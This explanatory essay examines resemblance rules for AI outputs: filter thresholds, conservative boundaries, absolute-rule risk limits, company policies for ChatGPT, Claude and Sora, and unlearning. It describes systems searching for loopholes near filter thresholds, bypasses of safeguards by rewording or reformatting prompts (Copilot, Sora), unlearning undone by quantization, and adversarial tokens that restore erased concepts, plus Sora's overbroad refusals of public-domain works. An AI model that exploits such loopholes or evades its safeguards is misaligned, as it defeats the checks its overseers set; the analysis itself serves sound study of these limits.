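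Resemblance rules invite this kind of search because the forbidden output is often the one people want most. Suppose an image service makes 100 candidate pictures of a plumber for each request. Their similarity to Mario is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and users prefer the more similar pictures. A filter removes every picture at 0.8 or above. If the service picked one of the remaining pictures at random, its similarity would average 0.4. If the service picked the one users would like best, the average would be about 0.79.

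Errors in the measure then matter a great deal. If the filter's scores are typically off by 0.05, a picture that scores 0.79 has roughly a 42% chance of truly being at 0.8 or above. The actual chance would be higher, because choosing the most Mario-like of the permitted pictures favors those the filter scores too low.

People behave the same way. The advertising agency in *Midler* could not get Bette Midler, so it hired the closest available substitute, and Yudkowsky points out that businesses often respond to a new law with a practice that barely complies with it. Sometimes lawmakers intend to allow this. Copyright law, for example, lets an author use another's idea without copying its expression. Bare compliance is a problem when the rule's threshold is only a rough proxy for the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

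The teacher's song doesn't raise this problem, because the podcaster wanted something cheerful and had no reason to want her chorus. Pressure toward the threshold comes from people wanting a particular reference, so it is strongest for famous characters, voices and authors.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that the reasoning was sound but mainly counted against one type of design, a system that maximizes an explicit goal and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties. Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone would build such a system, "because that looks totally doomed". He may prove right about very powerful systems, but an image service that ranks its pictures by predicted ratings and filters them has this design, with far lower stakes.

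Another reply is to let the system learn the general rule behind the patches. In the essay *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one. After several such patches, the robot could infer that it should not break any vase. A commenter added that this works when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole, as "no vases" is simpler than a list of colors, but fails badly when the loophole is simpler.

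A model could infer only part of a resemblance rule from examples. It could infer from bans on Mario, Pikachu and Elsa that it should not draw well-known characters. But it could not infer from any set of pictures that Winnie-the-Pooh as he appeared in the 1926 book has been free to use in the United States since 2022 while some later versions are still protected, because that depends on dates.

### Conservative boundaries and their cost

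Yudkowsky concludes that designers should approve a limited range of outputs instead of permitting everything except a list of bad ones. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains how a system might learn such a range from examples. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it includes numbers very unlike the examples, such as −1. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" even more so. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" excludes the most but is too complicated to be useful, because it just repeats the list.

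The article's practical example is a machine that has to make a burrito. Its owner could show it examples of poisoned burritos to avoid, but would have to think of every poison. With a conservative concept, five examples of good burritos might be enough, because a sixth that closely resembles them is unlikely to contain ricin.

A music company could work this way by approving only tunes close to ones it has licensed or that are in the public domain. It would no longer need a complete catalog of what to avoid. The cost is that it would refuse many harmless tunes. One reader of the article proposed training a classifier to minimize, apart from a term that rewards simplicity,

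> 100 × share of bad outputs approved + share of good outputs refused

Suppose a loose boundary approves 2% of infringing tunes and refuses 5% of lawful ones, for a total of 100 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 2.05. A tight boundary approves 0.1% of infringing tunes and refuses 90% of lawful ones, for a total of 1.0. The tight boundary does better under the formula, even though it refuses nine out of ten lawful tunes.

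Conservatism has a further drawback under a rule against resemblance. It favors tunes close to many approved tunes, which are ordinary ones and so more likely to match another tune by coincidence. If a company allowed only the 500 most common of the 16,807 possible five-note openings, the chance of producing any particular one of them would rise from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 500. Copyright law would probably allow a match that short and conventional, but a rule about voices might still penalize a company for choosing the most typical newsreader's voice it could make.

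Yudkowsky does not treat conservatism as a full solution either. If a system searches hard enough within the approved range, it may find the one dangerous item. The article suggests the system could show unusual steps to a person before taking them. This review would be much more practical for a composer who makes ten tunes a week than for a service that makes ten million.

### Absolute bans when nothing is certain

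Conservative boundaries lower the risk of a match without removing it. Philosophers discuss a general version of this problem for rules that forbid an act whatever its benefits. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers how such a rule should apply to an act that has only some probability p of being the forbidden kind, and finds three possible answers.

If the rule forbids any risk at all, it forbids almost everything. Every new tune has some chance of matching a song somewhere, so a music model could produce nothing. If the rule applies only when p is exactly 1, it forbids almost nothing, because a company is never completely certain that a tune infringes. The remaining answer is a limit between 0 and 1, and it lets violations accumulate. With a risk of ε per output, the expected number of violations in n outputs is n × ε, and the probability of at least one,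 if the risks are independent, is

> 1 − (1 − ε)^n

If each tune has a one-in-a-million chance of violating the rule, a single tune is very safe, but a million tunes have a 63% chance of including at least one violation. In a billion tunes, the company should expect a thousand violations.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) uses a similar problem to attack absolute moral rules. In its example, which Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them. Your morality allows you to kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and you do not know whether the skiers realize what they are doing. Suppose you may shoot someone if the chance that they are innocent is below 5%, and the chance is 4% for each skier. You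 may then shoot either one, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. The result is stranger if you can hit both with one bullet, because a single act then carries a risk above the 5% limit.

Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and never adding up the risks. That would let a music company go on producing tunes forever if each carried a one-in-a-million risk. Tarsney concedes the awkward result that you may kill both skiers with one bullet only if you could also have shot them one at a time. In another of Tarsney's cases, an alien with a thousand fingers can press a thousand buttons, each with a 1% risk of killing an innocent person, or a master button that does the same as all of them. It is hard to see why the choice of button should matter.

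Releasing a music model is a lot like pressing the master button. Users make a billion requests, but the company decides only once to release the model, and can be practically certain that some violations will follow. Huemer raises the same point about criminal courts. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it would seem wrong to set up any court system, since every system will convict some innocent people.

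Absolutists can reply that what matters is the risk to each individual. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) answer Jackson and Smith along these lines in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*. If a thousand violations are spread at random across the owners of 100 million songs, each owner faces a risk of one in 100,000. A songwriter might reasonably accept that risk in return for a useful tool. But a famous song attracts far more than its share of near copies, so its owner's risk would need a separate calculation.

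### Barrington's rounding rule

A formal answer for AI systems comes from Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*. Each possible act gets two scores. Its duty weight measures how badly it would violate the system's duties, and its value measures everything else that is good or bad about it. The system calculates the expected duty weight of each act, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and picks the act with the best rounded figure. If acts tie, it picks the one with the highest expected value:

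> choose the best rounded E[duty weight]; break ties by the highest E[value]

Suppose an ordinary infringement has a duty weight of −1 and the rounding unit is 0.01. A tune with a one-in-a-million risk of infringement has an expected duty weight of −0.000001, which rounds to zero, so the system may produce it. A tune with a 3% risk has an expected duty weight of −0.03, which does not round to zero, so the system refuses, however good the tune is. The risk limit for an ordinary infringement is half the unit, or 0.5%.

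Because the rule rounds the expectation and not the probability, the more serious a violation would be, the lower the limit on its probability. For a violation 10,000 times as serious as an ordinary infringement, the limit falls to one in two million. The rule also gives sensible results when every option is risky. If a system had to choose between tunes with risks of 3.1% and 3.2%, it could pick the better tune, since both expectations round to −0.03. A rule that always minimized risk would select the 3.1% tune even if it sounded terrible.

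Barrington notes that someone could split one forbidden risk into many small ones, and suggests finer rounding for a system that has already taken some risk. For a music model, this amounts to a cap on total risk. If the company sets the cap at half an expected violation and each tune carries a one-in-a-million risk, the model reaches it after 500,000 tunes. It would then refuse the next user because of earlier users' requests. Tarsney finds a lifetime cap like this implausible for people, though it is a familiar way to run a factory with a pollution permit.

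Under Barrington's proposal, developers would also penalize a system during training for taking an excessive risk, even when nothing went wrong. A medical system that prescribed a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient would lose points even if the patient recovered. A music model would likewise lose points for a tune with a 3% risk of matching an existing one, even if it turned out to match nothing. Alternatively, developers could train one part of the system to seek value and another to veto unacceptable risks. The part that seeks value would learn what the other part vetoes, so Yudkowsky's problem could return, and Barrington accepts that such systems will look for loopholes in their duties.

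The main argument for absolute constraints, as Barrington gives it, is that an AI system that sets out to kill millions of people is much more likely to be faulty than justified, so a flat ban will rarely block anything good. This argument does not apply to matching tunes, because a match with a protected song is not similar evidence that the model is faulty. Ordinary weighing of harms and benefits seems more suitable there, and courts already do some of it when they decide how much an infringer must pay.

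One way to keep small risks from adding up is to measure risk by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable. The philosopher Martin Smith does this in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, and he lets people ignore the risk of a sufficiently abnormal outcome. Listing two abnormal outcomes together doesn't make either one normal, so these risks don't accumulate. But a chance match between short tunes resembles a lottery win, which is improbable without being abnormal, so the company probably couldn't ignore that risk on this account. It could ignore the risk of accidentally matching a whole page of somebody's prose, because such a match would call for an explanation.

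The other way is to forbid only what an agent intends. A bomber pilot may not know whether civilians will die but may be sure that he is not aiming at them. A rule against trying to imitate could therefore be absolute and still permit new tunes. Huemer reports Jackson and Smith's objection that people cannot be entirely sure of their own intentions, and adds the more serious objection that uncertainty returns when someone intends to harm a person who may or may not be innocent. Similarly, a user can deliberately imitate a song that has a 30% chance of still being under copyright.

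### A changing catalog and unknown references

A risk limit works only if someone can estimate the risk. For a resemblance rule, the estimate depends on the catalog of references, which changes. Suppose that on Monday the company compares a tune with every song in its database and finds no similarity score above 0.6. On Tuesday an archive adds the teacher's cassette, and the same tune now scores 0.95. If a tune has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any particular song, its chance of matching at least one is about 1% with ten million songs in the database and 63% with a billion.

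A safety test is therefore valid only for the catalog it used. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly that any fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world that an AI system's own operation creates. Music models are a simple example. People edit and release generated songs, some of those songs gain protection, and later generated songs must then avoid resembling the protected ones too.

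Spizzirri objects to closing a specification to revision, not to having one. On that view, a catalog updated daily is much better than a frozen list. Changes in what a rule's words mean are harder to fix, though. One of Spizzirri's examples is "transparency", which could just mean clear explanations until systems learned to give clear explanations that did not match how they actually worked. The meaning of "in the style of an artist" may be changing similarly, now that some artists train models on their own work and sell the output.

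The other difficulty is that a system cannot deliberately avoid a song it has no record of. Huemer gives the example of an office worker, Chris, who walks to the restroom without knowing that a bear is in the hallway. There is an objective reason to stay in the office, but Chris has no way to act on it. The company likewise cannot act on a reason to avoid the teacher's song if it does not know about the song. Tarsney similarly notes that the rule "do it only if you did not in fact promise otherwise" does not help someone who cannot remember whether they promised.

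A law can still hold the company liable. Liability would compensate the teacher and might encourage companies to pay for better catalogs, but it could not help the model choose which note to use.

Process rules can make this worse. If a developer leaves the teacher's song out of the training data so as not to use it, the model can't learn to avoid resembling it. The developer could use a clean-room arrangement in which a separate checker holds the song or a fingerprint of it, but a strict process rule might forbid that. Each rejection would also give the system that writes the tunes a little information about the song.

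### Where these rules fall on a scale of specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that the most dangerous AI systems should come with mathematical guarantees. A guarantee needs a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how well the system meets the specification. The paper ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. The examples in the right-hand column are not from the paper.

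| Level | Type of specification | A resemblance rule of this type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No rule |
| 1 | People judge by intuition | Jurors compare "total concept and feel" |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | "Do not imitate living artists" |
| 3 | Formal rules for a limited property | No run of 50 characters from a listed text |
| 4 | Logic on the outside, neural networks for some concepts | sim(y, c) ≥ t, with an embedding as sim |
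| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and people check | Separate audited tests for plot, character and wording |
| 6 | Comprehensive formal rules written by people | A full formal definition of substantial similarity |
| 7 | Everything people want, in every context | None |

The general formula for a resemblance rule reaches level 4 when a neural network supplies the similarity score. A proof that every output scores below t then shows only that the network gives low scores, even though the formula looks precise. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute measure can track harm well in ordinary cases but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the measure, as in the example of the plumbers. Level 3 rules, such as the ban on 50-character runs, avoid this uncertainty but miss paraphrases.

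Formal rules work best when the list of forbidden outputs is short. Nobody can list every protected song, but the designers of a DNA synthesizer can list in advance certain pathogens it must not make. A synthesizer that provably cannot make them is one of the group's examples of an achievable guarantee.

They also distinguish rules about a system's outputs from rules about what those outputs cause. The trademark test is the second kind, so a guarantee that a system meets it would be only as good as the model of buyers and markets the guarantee relies on.

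### Rules in ordinary language

Companies mostly write level 2 rules, and someone has to interpret them. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, suggest borrowing the law's method. An AI system's behavior would comply with a right if and only if a designated body would rule that it does. The body would decide only a small number of cases, from which the system would learn to predict the body's rulings and drop any plan likely to be ruled a violation.

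For a resemblance rule, the predicted ruling would replace both the similarity measure and the threshold. It would account for parody, licenses and common phrases, which a similarity score ignores. It would work less well when judges disagree. In the tattoo case, the jury found no infringement, but two of the three appeals judges said they would have found the opposite. The best prediction there might be a probability near one half, so the developer would again have to choose a limit on risk.

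In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He, Nimra Nadeem and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreement. They treated a panel of language models as reasonable readers and measured how consistently the panel applied written rules to 5,000 scenarios based on real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules made the judgments more consistent, as did giving the models instructions for interpreting the rules, similar to the canons judges use for statutes.

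Agreement helps users predict what a rule forbids, but it does not show that the rule is good. A panel could agree perfectly that every picture of a mouse infringes Disney's rights. Clearer wording also cannot settle a conflict between aims. Spizzirri observes that "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it, and much the same is true of "help users write in any genre, but do not imitate authors".

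### What a filter cannot decide from meaning

Some limits would remain even if everyone agreed on what a rule means. In *LLM Censorship*, David Glukhov and colleagues (2023) prove limits on filters that must judge outputs by meaning. One argument uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can correctly answer a nontrivial question about the behavior of every possible program. If a model can output programs and the filter must decide what they would do, the filter will sometimes be wrong or fail to answer. Another argument assumes a capable model and a user who can turn a harmless-looking output back into a forbidden one by a method the filter does not know. The filter then cannot tell what the output conveys from the output alone.

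Sarah Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard. They prove that for some models no efficient outside filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and describe a setting in which filtering the outputs is also infeasible. They conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model. Their result shows that such models exist, but not that every model is like this or that filters often fail in ordinary use.

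These theorems matter less for resemblance than for dangerous information. A tune is a finite list of notes, and a program that compares it with a finite catalog always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not apply. It could apply if the output were code that draws a picture or plays a tune when run. The arguments about hidden content also rely on the user wanting to get past the filter. A disguised poison recipe is still dangerous because its reader can recover it. A disguised tune, however, does not sound like the original until someone restores and plays it, and the rule can apply to that performance.

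The result about prompts is more relevant to rules that screen for forbidden requests, since a user who wants an imitation can ask for it in innocent terms. The podcaster was not hiding anything. A filter would have missed the teacher's chorus because her song was not in the catalog.

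## Building and enforcing the rule in deployed AI systems

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, has a one-sentence rule that requires the assistant to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while trying to help users. In one of the rule's two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the assistant declines to give them in full but offers to analyze the song's themes. In the other, a user asks to see a news article, and the assistant replies that it can't bypass paywalls.

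Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* calls the examples of a request for lyrics and a request for a paywalled article "importantly distinct". A resemblance rule covers the lyrics request because the response would copy a protected text. The paywall request concerns how the assistant gets the article, and the publisher could object even if the assistant described the news entirely in its own words.

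The sentence dates from the first Model Spec, in May 2024. OpenAI has revised the document twice since the October 2025 version, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes about teenagers, unsupported premises and other matters, but none to this rule. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior", but a rule in ordinary language like this one is only at level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

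OpenAI gives the rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor the developers who build on its models can switch it off. The rule does not cover how the model would know about a license, though a record label could argue that a chatbot quoting the label's own songs respects creators' rights. OpenAI is more trusting when users paste in restricted material. The assistant may translate, summarize or correct it, and should assume that the user has permission to provide it.

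### Anthropic's judgment and Anthropic's rules

Anthropic places instructions called system prompts before every conversation with its model Claude, and it publishes many of them. It also publishes a long statement of values, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which mostly asks Claude to use judgment about harm. Claude should consider how likely and how severe a harm is, whether the same material is freely available elsewhere, and what legal or reputational damage Anthropic might suffer. It should also imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them.

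Suppose 1,000 parents ask Claude for a birthday banner with a famous cartoon hedgehog on it. Nearly all of them would print one copy and throw it away after the party, so the harm to the character's owner looks tiny. The risk to Anthropic is larger, because the owner could sue one company over all 1,000 banners.

The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 removes this choice. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, includes the hedgehog banner as a worked example in which Claude recognizes Sonic from the description, declines to draw him, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, tried the same request and got the axolotl, in nearly the same words. His test shows that Claude can follow an example from its instructions, which is much easier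 than applying the rule to a character the instructions don't mention.

The rule on drawings is one of the most detailed resemblance rules any AI company has published. Claude may not draw a known character, even in a new pose, style or color. It must judge a request by how the finished picture would look, whatever names the request contains, and it must not substitute features that still produce the same character. It also must not tell a user how to make an original drawing look more like a known character. The rule allows public-domain works and the user's own artwork.

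For text, Anthropic forbids Claude from reproducing lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles "in whole or in part". This includes a chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time while claiming to have written the song. After declining a request, Claude also declines narrower versions of it for the rest of the conversation.

This list resembles the patches in Yudkowsky's story about the AI system and the drugs. Its items were probably added because one person asked for only the chorus and another asked for the notes. The instruction to judge the finished picture is an attempt to state the general rule behind such patches. Both the patches and the general rule can hurt honest users. A songwriter who wants help with her own published song can't prove to Claude that she wrote it, while OpenAI would have its model assume that she did.

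Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. A fixed year is easy to apply, but it doesn't match the law. Works from 1929 and 1930 are now in the public domain in the United States too, but Claude still refuses them. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, published in 1922, is exempt even though it stays under copyright in Britain until the end of 2035, because Eliot died in 1965.

Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence, since Anthropic added the section within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing it over song lyrics. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, contains no ban like the one in that section, but it lists an "ip_reminder" among the warnings that Anthropic may send the model automatically during a conversation. Anthropic also leaves parts of its prompts unpublished, as Willison points out, so users can't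 conclude that Opus 5 is allowed to draw Sonic.

### A limit of 15 words

In May 2025, Willison discussed a leaked prompt for Claude's web search tool. The prompt allowed at most one quotation per response, which had to be shorter than 15 words. It also banned lyrics in any form and warned against summaries of 30 words or more that could replace the original. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes a leaked prompt from June 2026 that still had the 15-word limit.

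The limit caps how much Claude may take. It would be a poor test of whether anyone copied, because a much shorter match would already be good evidence of copying. Fourteen words of English are about 80 characters long, and by the earlier formula for chance matches, the odds of finding such a passage by coincidence in ten terabytes of ordinary prose are about one in 140 billion. No evidence of copying is needed here, because Claude has just read the page it is quoting.

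Anyone can check a word count without a panel of listeners or an embedding model. But a word limit ignores the length of the work. Fourteen words are about 0.014% of a 100,000-word novel but can be an entire haiku, which is presumably why the prompt mentions haikus by name. The limit also applies to each response separately, so a user who asked 100 questions about one article could collect 1,400 words of it without any answer breaking the rule.

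### The European rule on outputs

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta declined. Under its copyright chapter, developers promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service or, for models released under an open-source license, to warn users about such uses in the documentation. They must also provide a contact point where copyright owners can complain.

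This rule covers only content that comes from the training data, so it doesn't cover the schoolteacher's 1994 song if the model was never trained on it, or a trademark that a user uploads and asks the model to redraw. The words "in an infringing way" leave the hard questions of similarity to copyright law. The code also sets no numerical limit on how often a model may fail, so a developer has to decide what is proportionate and defend that decision later.

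| Part of the rule | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's 15-word limit | Claude's rule on drawings | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Creators' work in general | Pages found by the search tool | Known characters, artworks, covers and logos | Protected works in the training data |
| Similarity measure | Open | A count of quoted words | Whether the picture is recognizable | Left to copyright law |
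| Threshold | Open | 15 words | Open | Left to copyright law |
| Observer | Open | None needed | The model itself | Left to the courts |
| Causal condition | Open | Built in, since Claude quotes a page it has read | None | Yes |

The entry for the observer of drawings strongly affects how much protection a character gets. A character that Claude recognizes gets strong protection, even against a vague description. The illustrator's fox from the earlier example gets none if Claude hasn't learned to recognize him, no matter how well the children who read her books know him.

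### Leaving works out of training

A company can apply its rule before training a model by removing works from the data. This suits material that is easy to recognize and that nobody wants in the output, such as the watermarks in Getty's case.

Famous characters are much harder to remove. They appear on T-shirts and lunchboxes, in fan art, and in the background of holiday photographs, often with no caption that a search for the name would find. The retraining experiments with near-duplicates showed the same problem in text. Even a company that buys its data can miss unwanted material. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as trained on licensed and public-domain pictures, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the training images came from other AI generators, including Midjourney. People had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library.

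Removal also prevents the model from recognizing what it should avoid, as with the teacher's song. Claude could decline to draw Sonic only because it knew that a fast blue hedgehog was Sonic.

### Unlearning

A company that has already trained a model can retrain it from scratch without the disputed work, but this is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model's parameters so that it behaves more as if it had never been trained on the work.

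In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues distinguish two goals that policymakers often treat as one. Removal takes the influence of particular training data out of a model, while suppression stops the model from producing particular outputs. A company can succeed at removal and still get the outputs it wanted to prevent, because models generalize from the remaining data.

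Suppose the illustrator's fox wears a yellow raincoat and carries a lantern. The company deletes every drawing of the fox and retrains from scratch, the most complete removal possible. The new model has still been trained on other pictures of foxes, raincoats and lanterns, so a user who describes all three may get a fox much like the illustrator's. To prevent this by removal alone, the company would also have to delete pictures of ordinary subjects that nobody owns.

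Suppression, by contrast, can hide every picture of the fox behind a filter while the drawings continue to influence the parameters. This is enough for an owner who cares only about the pictures people see, but it doesn't help in a court that treats the model itself as a copy, as the Munich court did in the case about song lyrics.

Existing unlearning methods often fail to fully remove the targeted knowledge. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models that had been trained to forget particular texts while remaining generally useful. The models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge. After 4-bit quantization, a routine step that rounds a model's parameters so that it runs on cheaper hardware, the average rose to 83%. The unlearning had apparently changed the parameters so little that rounding undid most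 of the change.

Image models have a similar weakness. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Minh Pham and colleagues examined seven methods for erasing subjects or styles and found that none fully removed its target. Without changing the models' parameters, they searched for an artificial "word" that would make each model draw the erased subject again, and they found one in every case. Someone who downloads the model could do this, but an ordinary user of a website couldn't.

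### Refusing requests and blocking matches

Developers can train a model to refuse by showing it requests paired with the desired refusals, or they can put the rule in a system prompt. Either way, the model has to recognize that the rule covers a request. Refusals therefore work best when a user asks plainly for something famous, and a model can mistake the mention of a name for a request to imitate, as ChatGPT did with authors' names. Refusals also don't prevent copying that nobody requested, as when Claude 3 Opus recited a Wikipedia passage in response to a harmless prompt.

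A program can instead check the text while the model is writing it. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues tested this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Their method stores every run of, say, ten tokens from the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that isn't there. Before the model adds a token, the program checks whether that token would complete a stored run. If so, the model has to choose another.

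This guarantees that the model never repeats ten tokens in a row from the listed texts. The model can still recite a text with small changes, such as a different word every few tokens or altered spacing and punctuation. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in a filter GitHub used for its programming assistant, Copilot. The filter blocked suggestions that matched public code, but a user could get a recognizable copy by asking for different formatting, such as all capital letters.

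Exact blocking was a reasonable start in 2022, and it still suits a news publisher that mainly wants to stop word-for-word copying, because the guarantee is firm and easy to test. But *CopyBench* later showed that the method leaves copied events and characters in place. The method also blocks legitimate repetition, so a lawyer who asks for the exact wording of a statute would get a version with mistakes in it.

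### Sora and "similarity to third-party content"

Checking the finished output comes closest to applying a resemblance rule as written, because the program evaluates what the user would see. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 shows how hard such checks are to get right for a general audience.

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing the videos. At first, users could generate copyrighted characters unless the owner had opted out. They filled the app with SpongeBob SquarePants and Pikachu, often in situations the owners would not have approved. OpenAI soon reversed the rule and required owners to opt in before users could generate their characters, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem*.

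About a week after the launch, users complained that the app was refusing almost everything. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes a reporter's request for a video of Dracula in Paris, which the app refused with a message that the content might violate its guardrails "concerning similarity to third-party content". It also refused Steamboat Willie and Winnie-the-Pooh, whose earliest versions are in the public domain.

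As a resemblance rule, the phrase in that message is very broad. It doesn't require copying, sets no threshold for similarity, and covers anything that belongs to or comes from someone else. Bram Stoker's 1897 novel is free for anyone to use, but it is still third-party content. OpenAI may have had a more careful rule internally. Universal's 1931 film of *Dracula* was still under copyright in the United States at the time, so a cautious filter might have been designed to block vampires who looked like Bela Lugosi. A user who wanted a different vampire couldn't tell from the message whether that was the rule.

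Sora's guardrail was too loose as well as too strict. 404 Media found that simply rewording a prompt still produced a recognizable recreation of a well-known Nintendo game. After Sora refused a request that named a real streamer, the outlet's reporter also got a video of someone who closely resembled him, with similar hair, glasses and voice.

These tests suggest that the app relied at least partly on the words of the request. 404 Media notes that blocking keywords is the simplest and cheapest method, and that checking finished images works better but costs more. The difference in cost is considerable for video, since a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 240 images, plus sound. OpenAI did not explain how its filter worked, and reporters made too few requests to measure how often it wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed a video.

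404 Media argues that OpenAI could only fix the problem by making Sora unlearn the copyrighted material, and that this would probably ruin the product. It's plausible that unlearning would ruin Sora, but Cooper and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would fix the problem. A model retrained without the Nintendo game could still produce something like it from a detailed description, so OpenAI would need to filter outputs anyway.

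An opt-in rule also needs a record of who has agreed. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora, so the same picture of Mickey Mouse would go from forbidden to allowed. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, less than seven months after the launch.

### Testing filters on known characters

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), by Luxi He and colleagues, tested whether models generate popular characters even when the prompt doesn't name them. The researchers asked several image models and one video model for 50 characters from films, television and games, each by name, by description and by a few keywords. GPT-4V, a model that can read pictures, judged whether the character appeared. A separate score measured whether the picture still showed what the user had asked for, such as a cartoon mouse or a plumber.

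The second score is needed because a filter that produced only blank pictures would never infringe, so a test that counted only infringements would rank it first.

Models drew many of the characters from prompts that didn't name them. The words "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to produce Mario. The most effective keywords were ones that often appeared near a character's name in the captions of a large public dataset. We would expect this if models learn to associate a character with any words that regularly appear near the name.

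Luxi He and colleagues then tested the safeguards companies were using. In one, which OpenAI used for its image generator DALL·E 3, a language model rewrites the request before it reaches the image model. Rewriting alone was not enough, because the new description often still identified the character. Adding a negative prompt further reduced the number of characters that appeared in the images.

Chiba-Okabe and Su later tested PREGen on the same 50 characters. By their figures, a filter that blocked only names would have let through about 27% of the characters, even if users described each character without trying many versions of the prompt. Combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts stopped nearly all of these.

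These results are more encouraging for famous characters than for lesser-known ones, because the service has to identify the character it should avoid. The 50 characters tested are among the most recognizable in the world, which probably makes them easier for the models to draw and for the judge to spot. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier. The newer evidence from Sora consists of reporters' examples, which show that a similar weakness remained but not whether it had become less common.

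### Removal after a complaint

If the earlier checks fail, the copyright owner can complain. Under a 1998 US law, websites that host users' uploads do not have to pay damages if they promptly remove infringing material after the owner notifies them. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the website then restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner sues.

This procedure removes only what owners notice, and only after people have seen it. It also suits uploads better than generated outputs. A website that removes a film can use a fingerprint of the file to block later uploads of it, but an image service that removes one picture of the fox still has the model that generated it, and the next user may get a fox with a slightly different raincoat. The law protects companies that store material at a user's direction, so it probably doesn't protect a company whose own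 model made the picture.

YouTube supplemented this procedure with an automatic system called Content ID. Copyright owners supply recordings and films, and YouTube compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track how many people watch it. Most owners choose the revenue. YouTube limits access to large owners with many works to protect, so the schoolteacher with a single song would not qualify.

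Matches can be coincidental here too. In 2018, the Australian musician Sebastian Tomczak reported five copyright claims against a ten-hour video of white noise he had generated himself. White noise is random, but all of it sounds much the same, and other people had registered their own.

According to YouTube's first copyright transparency report, Content ID made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. By 2024, the yearly total had passed two billion claims.

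### What the number of disputes reveals

The 0.5% figure measures how often uploaders dispute Content ID claims, so it doesn't show that the other 99.5% are correct. Many uploaders have little reason to dispute a claim. The video may be a clip of a birthday party that earns nothing, or the uploader may fear a formal copyright strike if the dispute fails. Some may also see no point in trying, because YouTube sends a dispute first to the party that made the claim.

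The uploaders won about 2.2 million disputes. If all of those claims were wrong, the total number of wrong claims depends on how many people with a good case bothered to dispute:

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Wrong claims in six months | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 million | 0.3% |
| One in 10 | 22 million | 3% |
| One in 100 | 220 million | 30% |

The published figures are consistent with every row of the table. Even the first row isn't a firm minimum, because an uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days. Some of the claims that lapsed this way may have been correct but worth too little for the claimant to defend.

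The 60% figure is also hard to interpret. Most disputes succeed, which might mean that Content ID makes many mistakes, or only that people rarely dispute a claim unless they have a strong case. Neither figure covers copies that the system missed, because those produce no claims to dispute.

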